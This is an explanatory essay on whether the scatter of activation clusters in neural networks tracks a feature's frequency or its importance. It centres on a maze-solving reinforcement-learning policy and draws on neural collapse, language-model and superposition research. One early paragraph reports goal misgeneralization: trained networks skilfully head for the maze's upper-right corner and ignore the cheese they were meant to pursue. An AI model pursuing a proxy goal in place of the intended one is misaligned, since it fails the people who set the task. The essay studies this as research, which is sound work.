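# Do activation clusters in neural networks reflect how often a feature appears or how much it matters?

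## A maze-playing network whose mouse pixels spread apart

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers often study a trained network by treating these numbers as coordinates. A layer with 64 channels has an activation space with 64 axes, and each set of 64 activations is a point in that space. Researchers can then label the points by the part of the input they come from, such as a wall or an animal. Each kind of thing they label is called a concept. Some concepts form tight clusters in activation space and others scatter widely, and it is not obvious what the difference reflects.

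Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. In the network's first layer, the corners of the maze formed small, regular clusters, while the points for the mouse lay far from one another and outside the cloud that everything else formed. This scatter might come from the mouse's rarity, since it fills only a handful of pixels, or from its importance, since it is the only object the network moves. Trim and Grayston raised both explanations and a third, based on what happens to be near the mouse in the image, but did not settle on one.

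### The game and the network

The maze is one of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite for training and testing game-playing networks. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite. A program generates the levels at random, which makes it hard for a network to succeed by memorising them. Each maze measures between 3×3 and 25×25 squares and is laid out with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method that leaves exactly one route between any two squares. The player sees the whole maze as a colour image of 64×64 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A network that plays such a game is called a policy network. It takes the image as input and outputs a probability for each action. Procgen offers 15 actions in every game, but only five have distinct effects in the maze (moving in each of the four directions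 and standing still).

Procgen normally puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues confined it to a region in the upper right corner. They trained networks on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward whenever the mouse reached the cheese. The training algorithm adjusts a network's weights to make actions that lead to reward more probable. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere after training, the networks often moved the mouse competently to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where a network keeps its skill in new conditions but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

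The size of the cheese region varied from one network to the next. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose the network whose training cheese always lay in the top-right 5×5 squares. Trim and Grayston evidently used the same one, since they returned to a layer and a channel that Mini and colleagues had singled out. The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers in three blocks, and no memory of earlier images. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of roughly 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge.

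### Turning an image into a cloud of points

Each channel in the first convolutional layer has 27 weights, one for each of the three colour values of each pixel in a 3×3 patch. At every location in the image, the channel multiplies the patch's 27 values by these weights and adds up the products. The layer has 64 channels, so it outputs 64 numbers at each of the 64×64 locations (the matching 64s are a coincidence).

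Researchers usually look at such output one channel at a time, as 64 separate pictures. Trim and Grayston began this way, and in the first layer they found channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that obviously picks out the mouse or the cheese.

Their second approach treats the 64 channel values at each location as a pixel vector, which is a point in a space with 64 axes. The first layer turns one image into 4,096 such points. Trim and Grayston compare this to block printing, where each carved block adds one colour and a shape that is plain in the finished print can be hard to find on any single block. Similarly, two pixel vectors that differ by only 0.5 in each of the 64 channels are 4 units apart, even though no single channel looks remarkable. That may be why the mouse stood out in the cloud of points but not in the channel-by-channel pictures.

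The input image is also a cloud of points, in a space with only three axes. Its pixels fall into four groups: floor, blocks, cheese and mouse. The floor's brown varies somewhat, but the mouse and the cheese each appear to be a single flat colour. This means that all the mouse's pixels coincide at one point in the input, and the first layer spreads them apart.

Trim and Grayston tried two standard algorithms for grouping the 4,096 points. Hierarchical clustering, in its usual form, starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until it reaches a set distance or number of clusters. K-means clustering needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres in the space, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points, until the assignments stop changing. In the shallow layers, hierarchical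 clustering produced groups that made sense to a human, while k-means tended to split natural groups and mix unlike pixels.

The authors wrote two tools to inspect the results. PixCol paints each cluster onto the image in a colour the user chooses, next to an earlier layer for reference, so the user can work out which part of the maze the cluster comes from. NDSP (n-dimensional scatter plot) shows a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional cloud of points and lets the user rotate the cloud to see it from other directions. The user can also move points between clusters by hand.

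### Corners in fours, and a scattered mouse

Corners formed the most regular clusters in the first layer. There are eight types of corner (inner or outer, top or bottom, left or right), and each had exactly four sub-clusters, probably because a 3×3 patch can meet a corner from four positions. The algorithm initially merged two of the clusters for outer bottom-left corners, which the authors noticed because it broke the pattern. They looked at the points in NDSP, judged that two clusters had come too close together, and split them by hand. The pattern is probably real, but in that one case the authors found it partly because they expected it.

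Walls and floor were less regular. Fitting a 25×25 grid into an image 64 pixels wide makes each square about 2.6 pixels wide, so some walls are thicker than others. Trim and Grayston attribute part of the inconsistency to this.

The mouse behaved differently from all of these. Its points spread apart and moved outside the cluster of all other classes. Hierarchical clustering put each mouse point in a class of its own, and k-means distributed the mouse points among other classes. Both results follow from how the algorithms work. A point far from everything else merges last, so it is still alone when the merging stops. K-means has no such option: every point must join one of the k centres, and points that lie far out in different directions will tend to have different nearest centres. The authors could tell what these points were only by tracing them back to their place in the image. (They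 write "cheese pixels" at this step, apparently a slip for mouse pixels.)

The cheese looked very similar to the mouse, though perhaps not as dispersed.

The published plots are weak evidence that the mouse points are more spread out than the corner points. Trim and Grayston made them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and shows the points from that angle. They fitted one plot to the corners and the other to the mouse, so the mouse plot spreads the mouse points as much as any view can, whatever their real distances. The hierarchical clustering result deserves more trust because the algorithm uses distances in all 64 dimensions rather than a particular view. But it doesn't show how much farther apart the mouse points are, and Trim and Grayston don't report the stopping rule or how they measured distance between clusters.

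They also looked at two deeper layers, with less success. In the second convolutional layer, the mouse seemed to expand into the corridors around it. They wondered whether the network was starting something like a flood fill, which spreads outward from a starting square along every open path, with "mouse goes right" travelling down one corridor and "mouse goes up" along another. They call these concepts fuzzy and ask for further investigation. A student project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found something similar in the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move.

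The third layer lies about halfway through the network, after eight convolutional layers. The image has shrunk to 16×16 locations with 128 channels each, so the cloud has only 256 points. Hierarchical clustering failed here. It produced one large class and put each remaining pixel in a class of its own, so being alone in a class no longer distinguished the mouse. The authors had the impression that the mouse was now pulling more pixels away from the rest, but they based this only on coloured images.

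### Three explanations and one maze

Trim and Grayston offer possible explanations without arguing for any of them. One is that an image contains far more corner pixels than mouse pixels. Another is a difference in "how the network will use the concepts". They also suggest that if the cheese really scatters less than the mouse, this may be because the cheese matters less, "since the mouse is the thing that moves", or because the mouse was close to more other concepts in the maze they examined, while brown floor surrounded the cheese on all sides.

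The comparison between mouse and cheese is more informative than the paper suggests. Each fills one square of the grid, which is six or seven pixels out of 4,096. If they scatter to different degrees, the number of pixels cannot explain the difference, but importance or surroundings could. The observation is shaky, though, because the paper says only that the cheese "may not be" as dispersed, and its remark about surroundings shows that the result could depend heavily on where the two objects happened to be.

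The rest of the study doesn't show which explanation is right either. The clustering results appear to come from a single maze. The researchers judged the scatter by eye and by how the clustering algorithms behaved, without calculating a measure of it. They did not test whether altering the mouse's activations would change the network's output. They also did not run the same analysis on an untrained network with random weights. Without that control, we can't tell whether the mouse pixels scatter because of something the network learned or because any set of 3×3 filters would scatter a small object of an unusual colour.

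Trim later replaced the fixed clusters with two ways of colouring the points more flexibly, but described the new results as too subjective to support firm conclusions. Those results don't include a measurement of the mouse's scatter.

### Spread and offset

The words "scattered" and "far out" cover two different properties, and the three explanations do not bear on them equally. Take a concept with n points x₁ to xₙ, and let m be the mean of those points. Let M be the mean of all points in the layer, whatever concept they belong to. Then:

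spread = (1/n) × the sum of ‖xᵢ − m‖² over the concept's points

offset = ‖m − M‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Spread is the mean squared distance of a concept's points from their own mean. Offset is the distance from that mean to the centre of the whole cloud.

The ten points below, from a layer with two channels, are enough to show the difference. Their overall mean is (0, 0).

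| Concept | Points | Mean | Spread | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) and (7, 0) | (6, 0) | 1 | 6 |
| B | (0, 4) and (0, −4) | (0, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) three times and (−2, −1) three times | (−2, 0) | 1 | 2 |

Concept A is a tight cluster far from the centre of the cloud, while concept B is widely scattered around the centre. The average squared distance of a concept's points from the overall mean equals the spread plus the square of the offset. This gives 1 + 36 = 37 for A and 16 + 0 = 16 for B, so A's points lie farther out on average even though A is more compact. Distance from the centre alone therefore doesn't show whether spread or offset is responsible.

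A network can mark a concept strongly without scattering its points, which produces a large offset with a small spread. Suppose one channel outputs 6 at every cheese pixel and 0 everywhere else. All the cheese points, and therefore their mean, move six units along that channel's axis, but the distances among the points don't change. The points scatter only if something differs from one to the next, such as the surrounding pixels. This weakens the case that importance causes scatter, because a strong and consistent signal for an important object would show up in the offset.

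The mouse points seem to have a large spread, since hierarchical clustering would have kept a compact group together however far it lay from the other points. Their offset is less certain. Trim and Grayston report that the mouse points can appear all around the other points, and that rotating the view can also bring them all to one side. The second view is only weak evidence that they share a direction away from the rest. In a 64-dimensional space, seven linearly independent points always have some direction along which all seven take the same positive value, so a patient user rotating the plot has a good chance of finding a view that lines them up.

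### Frequency and importance

"How often a feature appears" also has two meanings. Pixel count is the number of pixels a concept fills in one image, and prevalence is the share of training inputs that contain the feature. The mouse, the cheese and corners appear in every training image for the maze network, so all three have a prevalence of 100%. The cheese is always present because the episode ends when the mouse reaches it. Corners and the mouse therefore differ in pixel count but not in prevalence, so results from an experiment that varies prevalence apply to the mouse only by analogy.

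Spread is an average, so a low pixel count does not inflate it by itself. For n independent points from the same distribution, the expected spread around their own mean is slightly lower than the true value, at (n − 1)/n of it, or about 86% for seven points. If a low pixel count makes the mouse's pixels spread apart, it must do so through training, for instance because so few pixels contribute little to the updates that shape the first layer's weights.

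Functional importance is how much the network's behaviour changes when someone alters or removes its representation of a feature. Researchers measure it by changing activations inside the running network and comparing the action probabilities before and after. The result depends on the change, so deleting the mouse from a layer may have a larger or smaller effect than moving it to another square. Mini and colleagues intervened in this way on eleven channels that track the cheese. Trim and Grayston inferred the mouse's importance from its role in the game. That inference is reasonable because the right move depends on where the mouse stands, but it doesn't measure how much the network's output depends on the scattered points in the first layer.

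## The case that spread reflects how often a feature appears

The small number of mouse pixels could produce their scatter through either the analysis or the network's training. Plots and clustering algorithms are affected by how many points a concept has, so a small group may look scattered even if its points are no farther apart than those of a large one. In that case, the scatter isn't evidence of what the network learned. Training is also affected by how often a feature appears, because a network's weights change mostly to fit whatever makes up most of the data. If this causes the scatter, rare features should spread apart in other networks too, including some where researchers know how often each feature appeared.

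### How common points set the axes of a plot

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Trim and Grayston used for their plots, compares the variance of the points along different directions. Represent a direction by a vector u of length 1. If the cloud has N points and their overall mean is M, then:

variance along u = (1/N) × the sum of (u · (xᵢ − M))² over all points

PCA finds the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on. The interactive guide *Dimensionality Reduction Playground* describes the usual calculation, which computes the covariance matrix and finds its eigenvectors. The covariance matrix records how each pair of channels varies together. The eigenvectors are the directions, and their eigenvalues are the variances along them. A two-dimensional plot uses the two directions with the largest variances.

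Every point has the same weight in the sum, so a concept's influence on the axes depends on how many points it has. A concept that makes up a share p of the points, at a typical (root mean square) distance d from M along u, contributes p × d² to the variance. The mouse fills only six or seven pixels, but a block of 2×3 pixels overlaps the 3×3 patches of 4×5 = 20 locations. About 20 of the 4,096 points therefore carry some trace of the mouse, so p is about 0.5%. To add as much variance as a class with 30% of the points, these points must typically lie √(0.3 ÷ (20/4,096)), or about 7.8, times as far from M along u as the points in that class.

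In a PCA fitted to the whole layer, walls, floor and corners usually determine the axes. Plotting the mouse on those axes may hide much of its scatter. This effect makes rare concepts look more compact, so it can't explain why the mouse looks scattered.

A PCA fitted only to a concept's own points has the opposite effect, since it picks the two directions in which those points vary most. The effect is largest for small groups. Twenty points can vary in at most 19 independent directions, so the top two must account for at least 2/19 of the variation, or 11%. For thousands of points that vary equally in all 64 directions, the top two account for only 2/64, or 3%. On plots drawn to the same scale, the small group would look at least 1.8 times as wide as a large group with the same total spread. Real corner points don't vary equally in all directions, so the difference in the maze network could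 be smaller.

Trim and Grayston caption their two plots "PCA applied to different points", which suggests that they fitted PCA separately for each plot. In the same caption, they ask whether the plots differ because corners have so many more pixels. If the fits were separate, pixel counts would explain part of the difference, whatever the network had learned.

The mouse points may gather on one side of the view because of how the scatter-plot tool rotates. Trim explains on his project page, *n dimensional interactive scatter plot ndisp*, that the user turns the cloud by dragging the mean of the selected points. Suppose 20 points lie at the same distance r from the centre, in 20 mutually perpendicular directions. Each has a component of r/√20, or about 0.22r, along the direction of their mean, so dragging the mean to one side of the screen moves all 20 points that way, even though no two of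 them share a direction.

### Why a few points end up in clusters of their own

The number of points also affects hierarchical clustering. Suppose two concepts each have points spaced evenly along a line 10 units long. One has 20 points and the other has 1,229, which is 30% of 4,096. The algorithm merges two clusters whenever their closest points are at most 0.1 units apart.

| | 20 points | 1,229 points |
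|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbours | 0.53 | 0.008 |
| Spread | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Number of clusters | 20 | 1 |

The two concepts have nearly the same spread, yet the algorithm leaves every point of the concept with fewer points in its own cluster. The difference is smaller when points fill more dimensions. In a six-dimensional region, it takes about sixty times as many points to halve the typical gap between them. Other rules for measuring the distance between clusters would also give different results.

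The maze image makes the problem worse because it is repetitive. Two identical 3×3 patches produce identical points whatever the network's weights are, and a maze contains many nearly identical corners. Each of the 32 corner clusters contains one view of one type of corner, collected from all over the maze. The image has only one mouse, and each of the 20 locations around it covers a different part of it, so Trim and Grayston were comparing 20 different views of one object with clusters that each repeat a single view many times.

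They could have checked this by keeping only 20 corner points, chosen at random, and running the algorithm again. If the 32 clusters are equally common, an average of 20 × (31/32)¹⁹, or about 11, of those points would be the only one from their cluster. Rarity alone would isolate more than half of the corner points without moving any of them away from the other concepts.

K-means also gives most of its centres to common concepts. It places centres to reduce the total squared distance from all points to their nearest centre, and giving a concept with only 20 points its own centre reduces that total very little unless those points lie far from everything else.

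One effect of sample size works the other way. The range of a sample, the distance between its two most extreme values, tends to grow with sample size, while the variance does not. For draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 3.7 standard deviations with 20 draws and 6.5 with 1,000. Anyone who judges scatter by the outermost points will therefore tend to overestimate the spread of common concepts. Trim and Grayston judged the scatter by eye, which should have made the corners look wider and the mouse narrower.

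### Frequency during training

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs, usually averaged over the training data. A class with n of the N examples has a weight of n/N in that average, as it does in PCA. Each update follows the gradient of the loss, so common classes usually contribute most of the update, though an example's contribution also depends on how sensitive the loss is to the network's response to that example.

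The most developed theory of what this does to activations concerns networks that sort inputs into classes. The last layer of such a network has a vector of weights for each class, known as a classifier vector. The network chooses the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the activations. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied these layers in 2020, using datasets with equal numbers of examples in each class. They kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data, and found a pattern that they named neural collapse:

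- All the points of a class converge on the class mean, so the spread falls towards zero.
- The class means end up equally far from their overall mean, with equal angles between them that are as large as possible. For K classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- Each classifier vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
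- The network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, worked out what happens when some classes are rare. They replaced everything below the last layer with activations that were free to vary within a limit on their average squared length, then looked for the activations and classifier vectors that gave the lowest loss. Their datasets had classes of two sizes, and R was the ratio of examples in a common class to examples in a rare one. As R rose, the classifier vectors of the rare classes turned towards one another, and beyond a certain value of R they were identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then assigns the same probability to every rare class, whatever the input.

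They found the same effect in real networks when they trained two types of image classifier on CIFAR10 (small photographs) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which have ten classes each. Three, five or seven of the classes kept all their 5,000 or 6,000 training images, and the researchers divided the number in every other class by R. After 350 passes through the data, the angles between the rare classes' vectors had shrunk to zero wherever R was large enough. In another test, they fixed each rare class at five or six images and added images only to the common classes. Accuracy on new images of the rare classes still got worse at R = 1,000. A network can therefore recognize a feature less accurately when the feature becomes relatively rarer, even if the number of examples of it stays the same.

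Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, traced the distortion to how the loss is averaged. They averaged the loss within each class first and then across classes, which gave every class the same weight. They proved that minimizing this loss gives ordinary neural collapse even when class sizes are unequal. The data are the same under both ways of averaging, so the distortion depends on a class's share of the loss. Their proof treats activations as free variables of fixed length, so a real network need not reach this arrangement.

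Rarity changes how classes lie relative to one another but leaves the spread within each class close to zero. Minority collapse happens to the classifier vectors, and Fang and colleagues predict that, under mild conditions, the activations of every class still converge on that class's mean. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) describes later work in which within-class collapse often persists when classes are unequal in size, although the regular arrangement of class means and classifier vectors may break down.

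Real networks don't always reach the arrangement that theory predicts, which leaves some room for doubt. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) derived the arrangement for unequal classes and found that networks converged to it less well as the imbalance grew. Rare classes might keep some extra spread in a network that is still converging, but the result is about the arrangement as a whole, not rare classes in particular.

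Pixel classes are a closer match for the maze. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and some classes fill far more pixels than others. *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* (2023) reports that this imbalance, together with correlations between classes that appear in the same context, breaks the symmetry of the class means and classifier vectors. A penalty that pushed the means back towards symmetry improved the results. This finding is again about means, so it is closer to offset than to spread.

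Classes can also differ in spread when they have equal numbers of examples. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) treats unequal class sizes and unequal spreads as separate causes of uneven accuracy, and its main experiments use classes of equal size to isolate the effect of spread. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classes collapsed almost completely, with the variation within a class averaging about 0.00075 of the length of the class mean. Full collapse didn't occur in the other settings.

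All these results come from the last layer of networks trained on labelled classes. The mouse's activations scatter in the first layer of a network that is trained with rewards and not to label pixels. Even if rare classes did scatter in a classifier's last layer, extending that result to the mouse would require a further argument.

### Frequent words and frequent facts

Language models offer a more direct comparison, because researchers can count how often a word appears in the training text and measure the spread of its activations. BERT, an early language model, produces a vector of 768 numbers for each occurrence of a word, and the vector changes with the surrounding sentence. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) collected ten Wikipedia sentences for each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere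 containing each word's ten vectors. Using the same number of sentences for every word was important, because a sphere around more vectors would tend to be larger.

More frequent words had larger spheres. The correlation between a sphere's radius and the logarithm of its word's frequency was 0.62, and other measures, such as the average distance between a word's points, gave similar results.

Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, which accounts for much of the pattern. In a smaller set of about 1,250 words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, and the number of dictionary senses alone explained 45%. Together they explained 58%, so frequency added 13 percentage points beyond the number of senses. Zhou and colleagues also compared BERT's two vectors for a word in pairs of sentences where experts had judged its meaning to be the same. The vectors were still less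 similar, on average, for frequent words, so multiple meanings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, neither test rules out the possibility that common words' vectors vary more because the words appear in a greater variety of sentences.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts instead of single words. They used three language models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and 24 types of fact, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays. For each type, they fitted a linear formula to eight examples to convert the model's activations for a subject ("France") into its activations for the answer ("Paris"). They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's activations so that the model would give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis played the guitar instead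 of the trumpet.

These edits worked best for facts that were common in the training text. Across the types of fact, the success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and answer appeared together. Success rates averaged above 90% once that number passed roughly 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the threshold held from early in training to the end, so success depended on exposure to the particular facts rather than on how long the model had trained.

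The models could also answer correctly about rare facts without representing them in this simple form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. A star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average.

The link is strong enough to estimate how often an answer appeared in the training text from how well the linear formula works. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this on OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used the probability the language model assigned to the correct answer.

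Frequency clearly shows up in these models, but in how consistently points fit a linear formula rather than in how far they spread. Points can lie far apart and still fit one linear formula, as points along a straight line do. The result from Merullo and colleagues is also a correlation, because they used existing training data. Other experiments set a feature's prevalence at 50% or 10% and compare the outcomes.

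### Rare things should be compact

The main difficulty for the frequency view is that the evidence on spread goes against it. If rarity made activations scatter, rare words would have the widest spheres in BERT, but they have the narrowest. If the BERT pattern held in the maze, corners would be scattered and the mouse compact. In neural collapse, rarity has no consistent effect on spread. A defender of the frequency view could reply that words and pixels are too different to compare, but could then no longer use the language-model results as support.

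Merullo and colleagues' findings are easier to reconcile with a scattered mouse. If a network needs many examples before it treats a type of fact consistently, it might also treat the various views of a rare object inconsistently. But the mouse's pixels are rare only relative to other pixels. The mouse itself was in every image during 200 million time steps of training, tens of thousands of times the exposure that the language models needed. According to *understanding and controlling a maze solving policy*, a post about the same network, the mouse also always starts in the bottom-left corner, so the network must have seen it there many times.

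Relative rarity could still matter if training tightens the clusters of common concepts and leaves rare ones as scattered as the initial random weights made them. In that case, an untrained network should scatter the mouse points about as much as the trained one does, and the corner points much more. But this is unlikely to happen in the first layer. In a classifier's last layer, each class has its own vector, which may get few updates if the class is rare. The maze network's first layer applies the same 1,728 weights at every location, so none of them are used only for the mouse. Walls and corners may well determine most of those weights' values, but the resulting weights could just as easily pull the mouse points together as push them apart. The frequency view therefore doesn't predict either result without a further assumption about the weights.

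The frequency explanation remains viable as a claim about measurement. A single maze contains one mouse and many copies of each corner, so a clustering algorithm groups the corner points but leaves the mouse points isolated. Fitting the plots separately then exaggerates the contrast. This would also explain why the cheese, which also appears only once per maze, looked so similar to the mouse. If the explanation is right, the isolated mouse points will form groups, one for each view of the mouse, once researchers combine many mazes. But it doesn't explain why the mouse points lie so far outside the rest of the cloud, because deleting most of an image's corner points wouldn't move the remaining points.

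## The case that spread reflects how much a feature matters to behaviour

The mouse's role in the game might explain why the mouse points lie so far from the other points, which a low pixel count doesn't explain. Training changes every layer in whatever way reduces the loss. Later layers have to distinguish inputs that call for different actions, so training should push the points for those inputs apart. Differences between inputs that call for the same action are useless and can shrink. A concept's importance would then determine how much of activation space it takes up, and the mouse would take up a lot.

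### How training could push points apart

The effect is visible in a single update. Suppose a layer multiplies each input patch by a matrix of weights W, so that the patches x₁ and x₂ produce the points Wx₁ and Wx₂. Let d = x₁ − x₂ be the difference between the patches. The gradient at each point is the direction in which moving the point would raise the loss fastest. If the loss would fall when the two points moved in opposite directions, the gradients are g at one point and −g at the other. An update with step size η then has this effect:

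change in (Wx₁ − Wx₂) = −η × ‖d‖² × g

This pushes the points in opposite directions, each of which lowers the loss. If both points have the same gradient g, the difference between them changes by −η × (‖x₁‖² − ‖x₂‖²) × g, which is zero when the patches have equal length.

The update amplifies distinctions that matter to behaviour, but irrelevant ones shrink only if something other than the update acts on them, such as a penalty on large weights. Irrelevant distinctions can also be small from the start, if the initial weights are so small that nearly everything in the trained layer comes from training.

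In the maze, the right move depends on where the mouse is. The cheese's position was less informative, because the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares during training. Trim and Grayston found some signs that the network made little use of the cheese. In a convolutional layer of the second block, several channels were active near the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. One of their explanations is that the network learned to ignore the cheese because it kept appearing in similar places. However, the mouse was in the top-right corner of the maze they used, so the channels may have responded to the corner instead.

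They also made saliency maps, which colour an image by how much each pixel contributes to the network's output. When the cheese was in the bottom left, the map highlighted the mouse and the top-right region but barely the cheese, and the network gave moving right a probability of 69%. This was only one maze, and the cheese must have had some effect on the network's behaviour, since some channels track the cheese and the mouse often reached it even when the route led away from the corner.

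### A model with adjustable importance

Nobody chose how important the mouse would be to the maze network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a much simpler network in which the researchers set the importance of each feature themselves. The network takes a list of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature of an imagined input. It compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to reconstruct the original:

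h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature fully and 0 if the network doesn't represent it. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each feature is zero with probability S, known as its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss adds up the squared errors:

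L = the sum of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs and features

The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error in feature i counts in the training objective, so it can affect how the network represents that feature. Functional importance, by contrast, is a property of the finished network.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions. The result depended on sparsity:

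- When the features were always present, the two most important ones got a dimension each and the network ignored the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the network represented the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues call representing more than m features in m dimensions superposition. Overlapping directions cause interference, because the presence of one feature looks like a small amount of another. Sparse features rarely occur together, so interference has fewer chances to build up. ReLU also removes some of it. When only one of two features with opposite directions is present, the network computes a negative value for the other, and ReLU changes this to zero, the correct answer. Without ReLU, the network never used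 superposition and represented only the m most important features, whatever the sparsity.

A smaller experiment varied importance more directly, using a network with only one dimension for two features. The first feature's importance was fixed at 1, while the second's ranged from 0.1 to 10. The sparsity of both features also varied. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network ignored the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or gave the second the whole dimension. The transitions between these outcomes were abrupt.

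Changing how often a feature appears has similar effects. Five equally important features that each appear in 5% of inputs form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. If one of them appears more often, the others move away from it. If it appears less than about 40% as often as the others, the other four form two pairs of opposite directions and the network stops representing the rare feature.

### The cost of dropping a feature

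Frequency and importance have similar effects because the loss multiplies them together. Suppose the network drops a feature and always outputs zero for it. This costs nothing when the feature is absent. When the feature is present with value v, the error costs I × v². If the feature is present in a share p of inputs, the average cost is:

cost of dropping = p × I × E[v²]

Here E[v²] is the mean squared value of the feature when it is present, which is 1/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

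| | Present in | Importance | Mean squared value | Cost of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 50% of inputs | 1 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Feature B | 5% of inputs | 10 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to its frequency times its importance. If feature A is ten times as common as feature B, but B is ten times as important, the network loses the same amount by dropping either. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this formula with equal importances to predict the total loss from the features a network ignores. The prediction closely matched networks they trained to use little superposition.

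A network can do slightly better than outputting zero, because the constants in b allow it to output the feature's average value instead. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derived the resulting cost for features of equal importance. With importance included, it becomes:

cost of dropping = I × (p × E[v²] − p² × E[v]²)

The losses are now 0.104 for feature A and 0.160 for feature B. Feature B would need an importance of about 6.5 instead of 10 to match feature A. The simple product is therefore accurate only for rare features.

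The correction is largest for a feature that is always present. With p = 1, dropping the feature adds a loss of I times the variance of v, which is zero if the feature never changes. The mouse and the cheese are in every training image, so only their positions give the network information. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of k squares along one direction, the variance of its position is (k² − 1)/12. This is 52 for a maze 25 squares wide but only 2 for the training region, so the loss from always guessing the middle of the region would have been 26 times smaller than from guessing the middle of the whole maze. This is only an analogy, because the maze network's objective was to collect reward rather than reconstruct positions, but it shows how the cheese could matter less than the mouse without being any rarer.

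Neither formula lets a researcher recover both frequency and importance from the loss. If two features have equally long vectors in a trained network, one could be common and the other important. Counting how often each feature appears in the training data would reveal its frequency, but not how the vectors would have changed if its frequency or importance had been different. To separate the two causes, researchers have to train several networks, varying frequency or importance while holding the other fixed. The maze study examined only one network, so it could not separate them.

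The product of a feature's frequency and importance describes what the network loses by dropping that feature, but not how features interfere with each other. When feature i is present alone, its overlap with feature j causes an error in j, weighted by j's importance. The interference from i therefore depends on pᵢ × Iⱼ. Feature A often interferes with other features, while feature B rarely does, but an error in B adds more to the loss. The network may therefore arrange the two features differently even if dropping either one would increase the loss by the same amount.

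*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes the general rule for dividing up the space. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension the feature takes up, from 0 to 1. When the loss is as low as possible, a little extra capacity would reduce it equally for every feature that shares a dimension. Features that would reduce the loss more already have a full dimension, and features that would reduce it less have none. According to the paper, this allocation depends on "a mixture of importance and sparsity".

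Even the product doesn't always determine which features a network represents. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features with the same frequency and importance, with an average of 50 present in each input. When m was small, some features had vectors of substantial length while others had vectors of almost zero length. Wider networks represented all 10,000. Because the features were interchangeable, the random starting weights presumably determined which ones the narrower networks dropped. A feature that a network doesn't represent may therefore be no rarer or less important than one it does.

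### Directions and spread

The toy model allocates directions, which is not the same as spreading points apart. Its activations are a sum of vectors, h = x₁W₁ + … + xₙWₙ, so the offset and spread of a concept follow from the definitions. Let the concept be all the inputs that contain feature i, and assume that features occur independently:

offset = (1 − pᵢ) × E[vᵢ] × ‖Wᵢ‖

spread = Var(vᵢ) × ‖Wᵢ‖² + the sum of Var(xⱼ) × ‖Wⱼ‖² over all other features j

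Var stands for variance. For a fully represented feature that is present in 5% of inputs, with values between 0 and 1, the offset is 0.475, and the feature itself contributes 1/12, or about 0.083, to the spread. The rest of the spread comes from other things that vary among the inputs.

Importance can lengthen a feature's vector, which increases the offset in proportion. A longer vector increases the spread only if the feature varies in strength. Rarity also increases the offset, because the overall mean is closer to a common feature's cluster than to a rare one's. If features A and B had vectors of length 1, the offset would be 0.25 for A and 0.475 for B.

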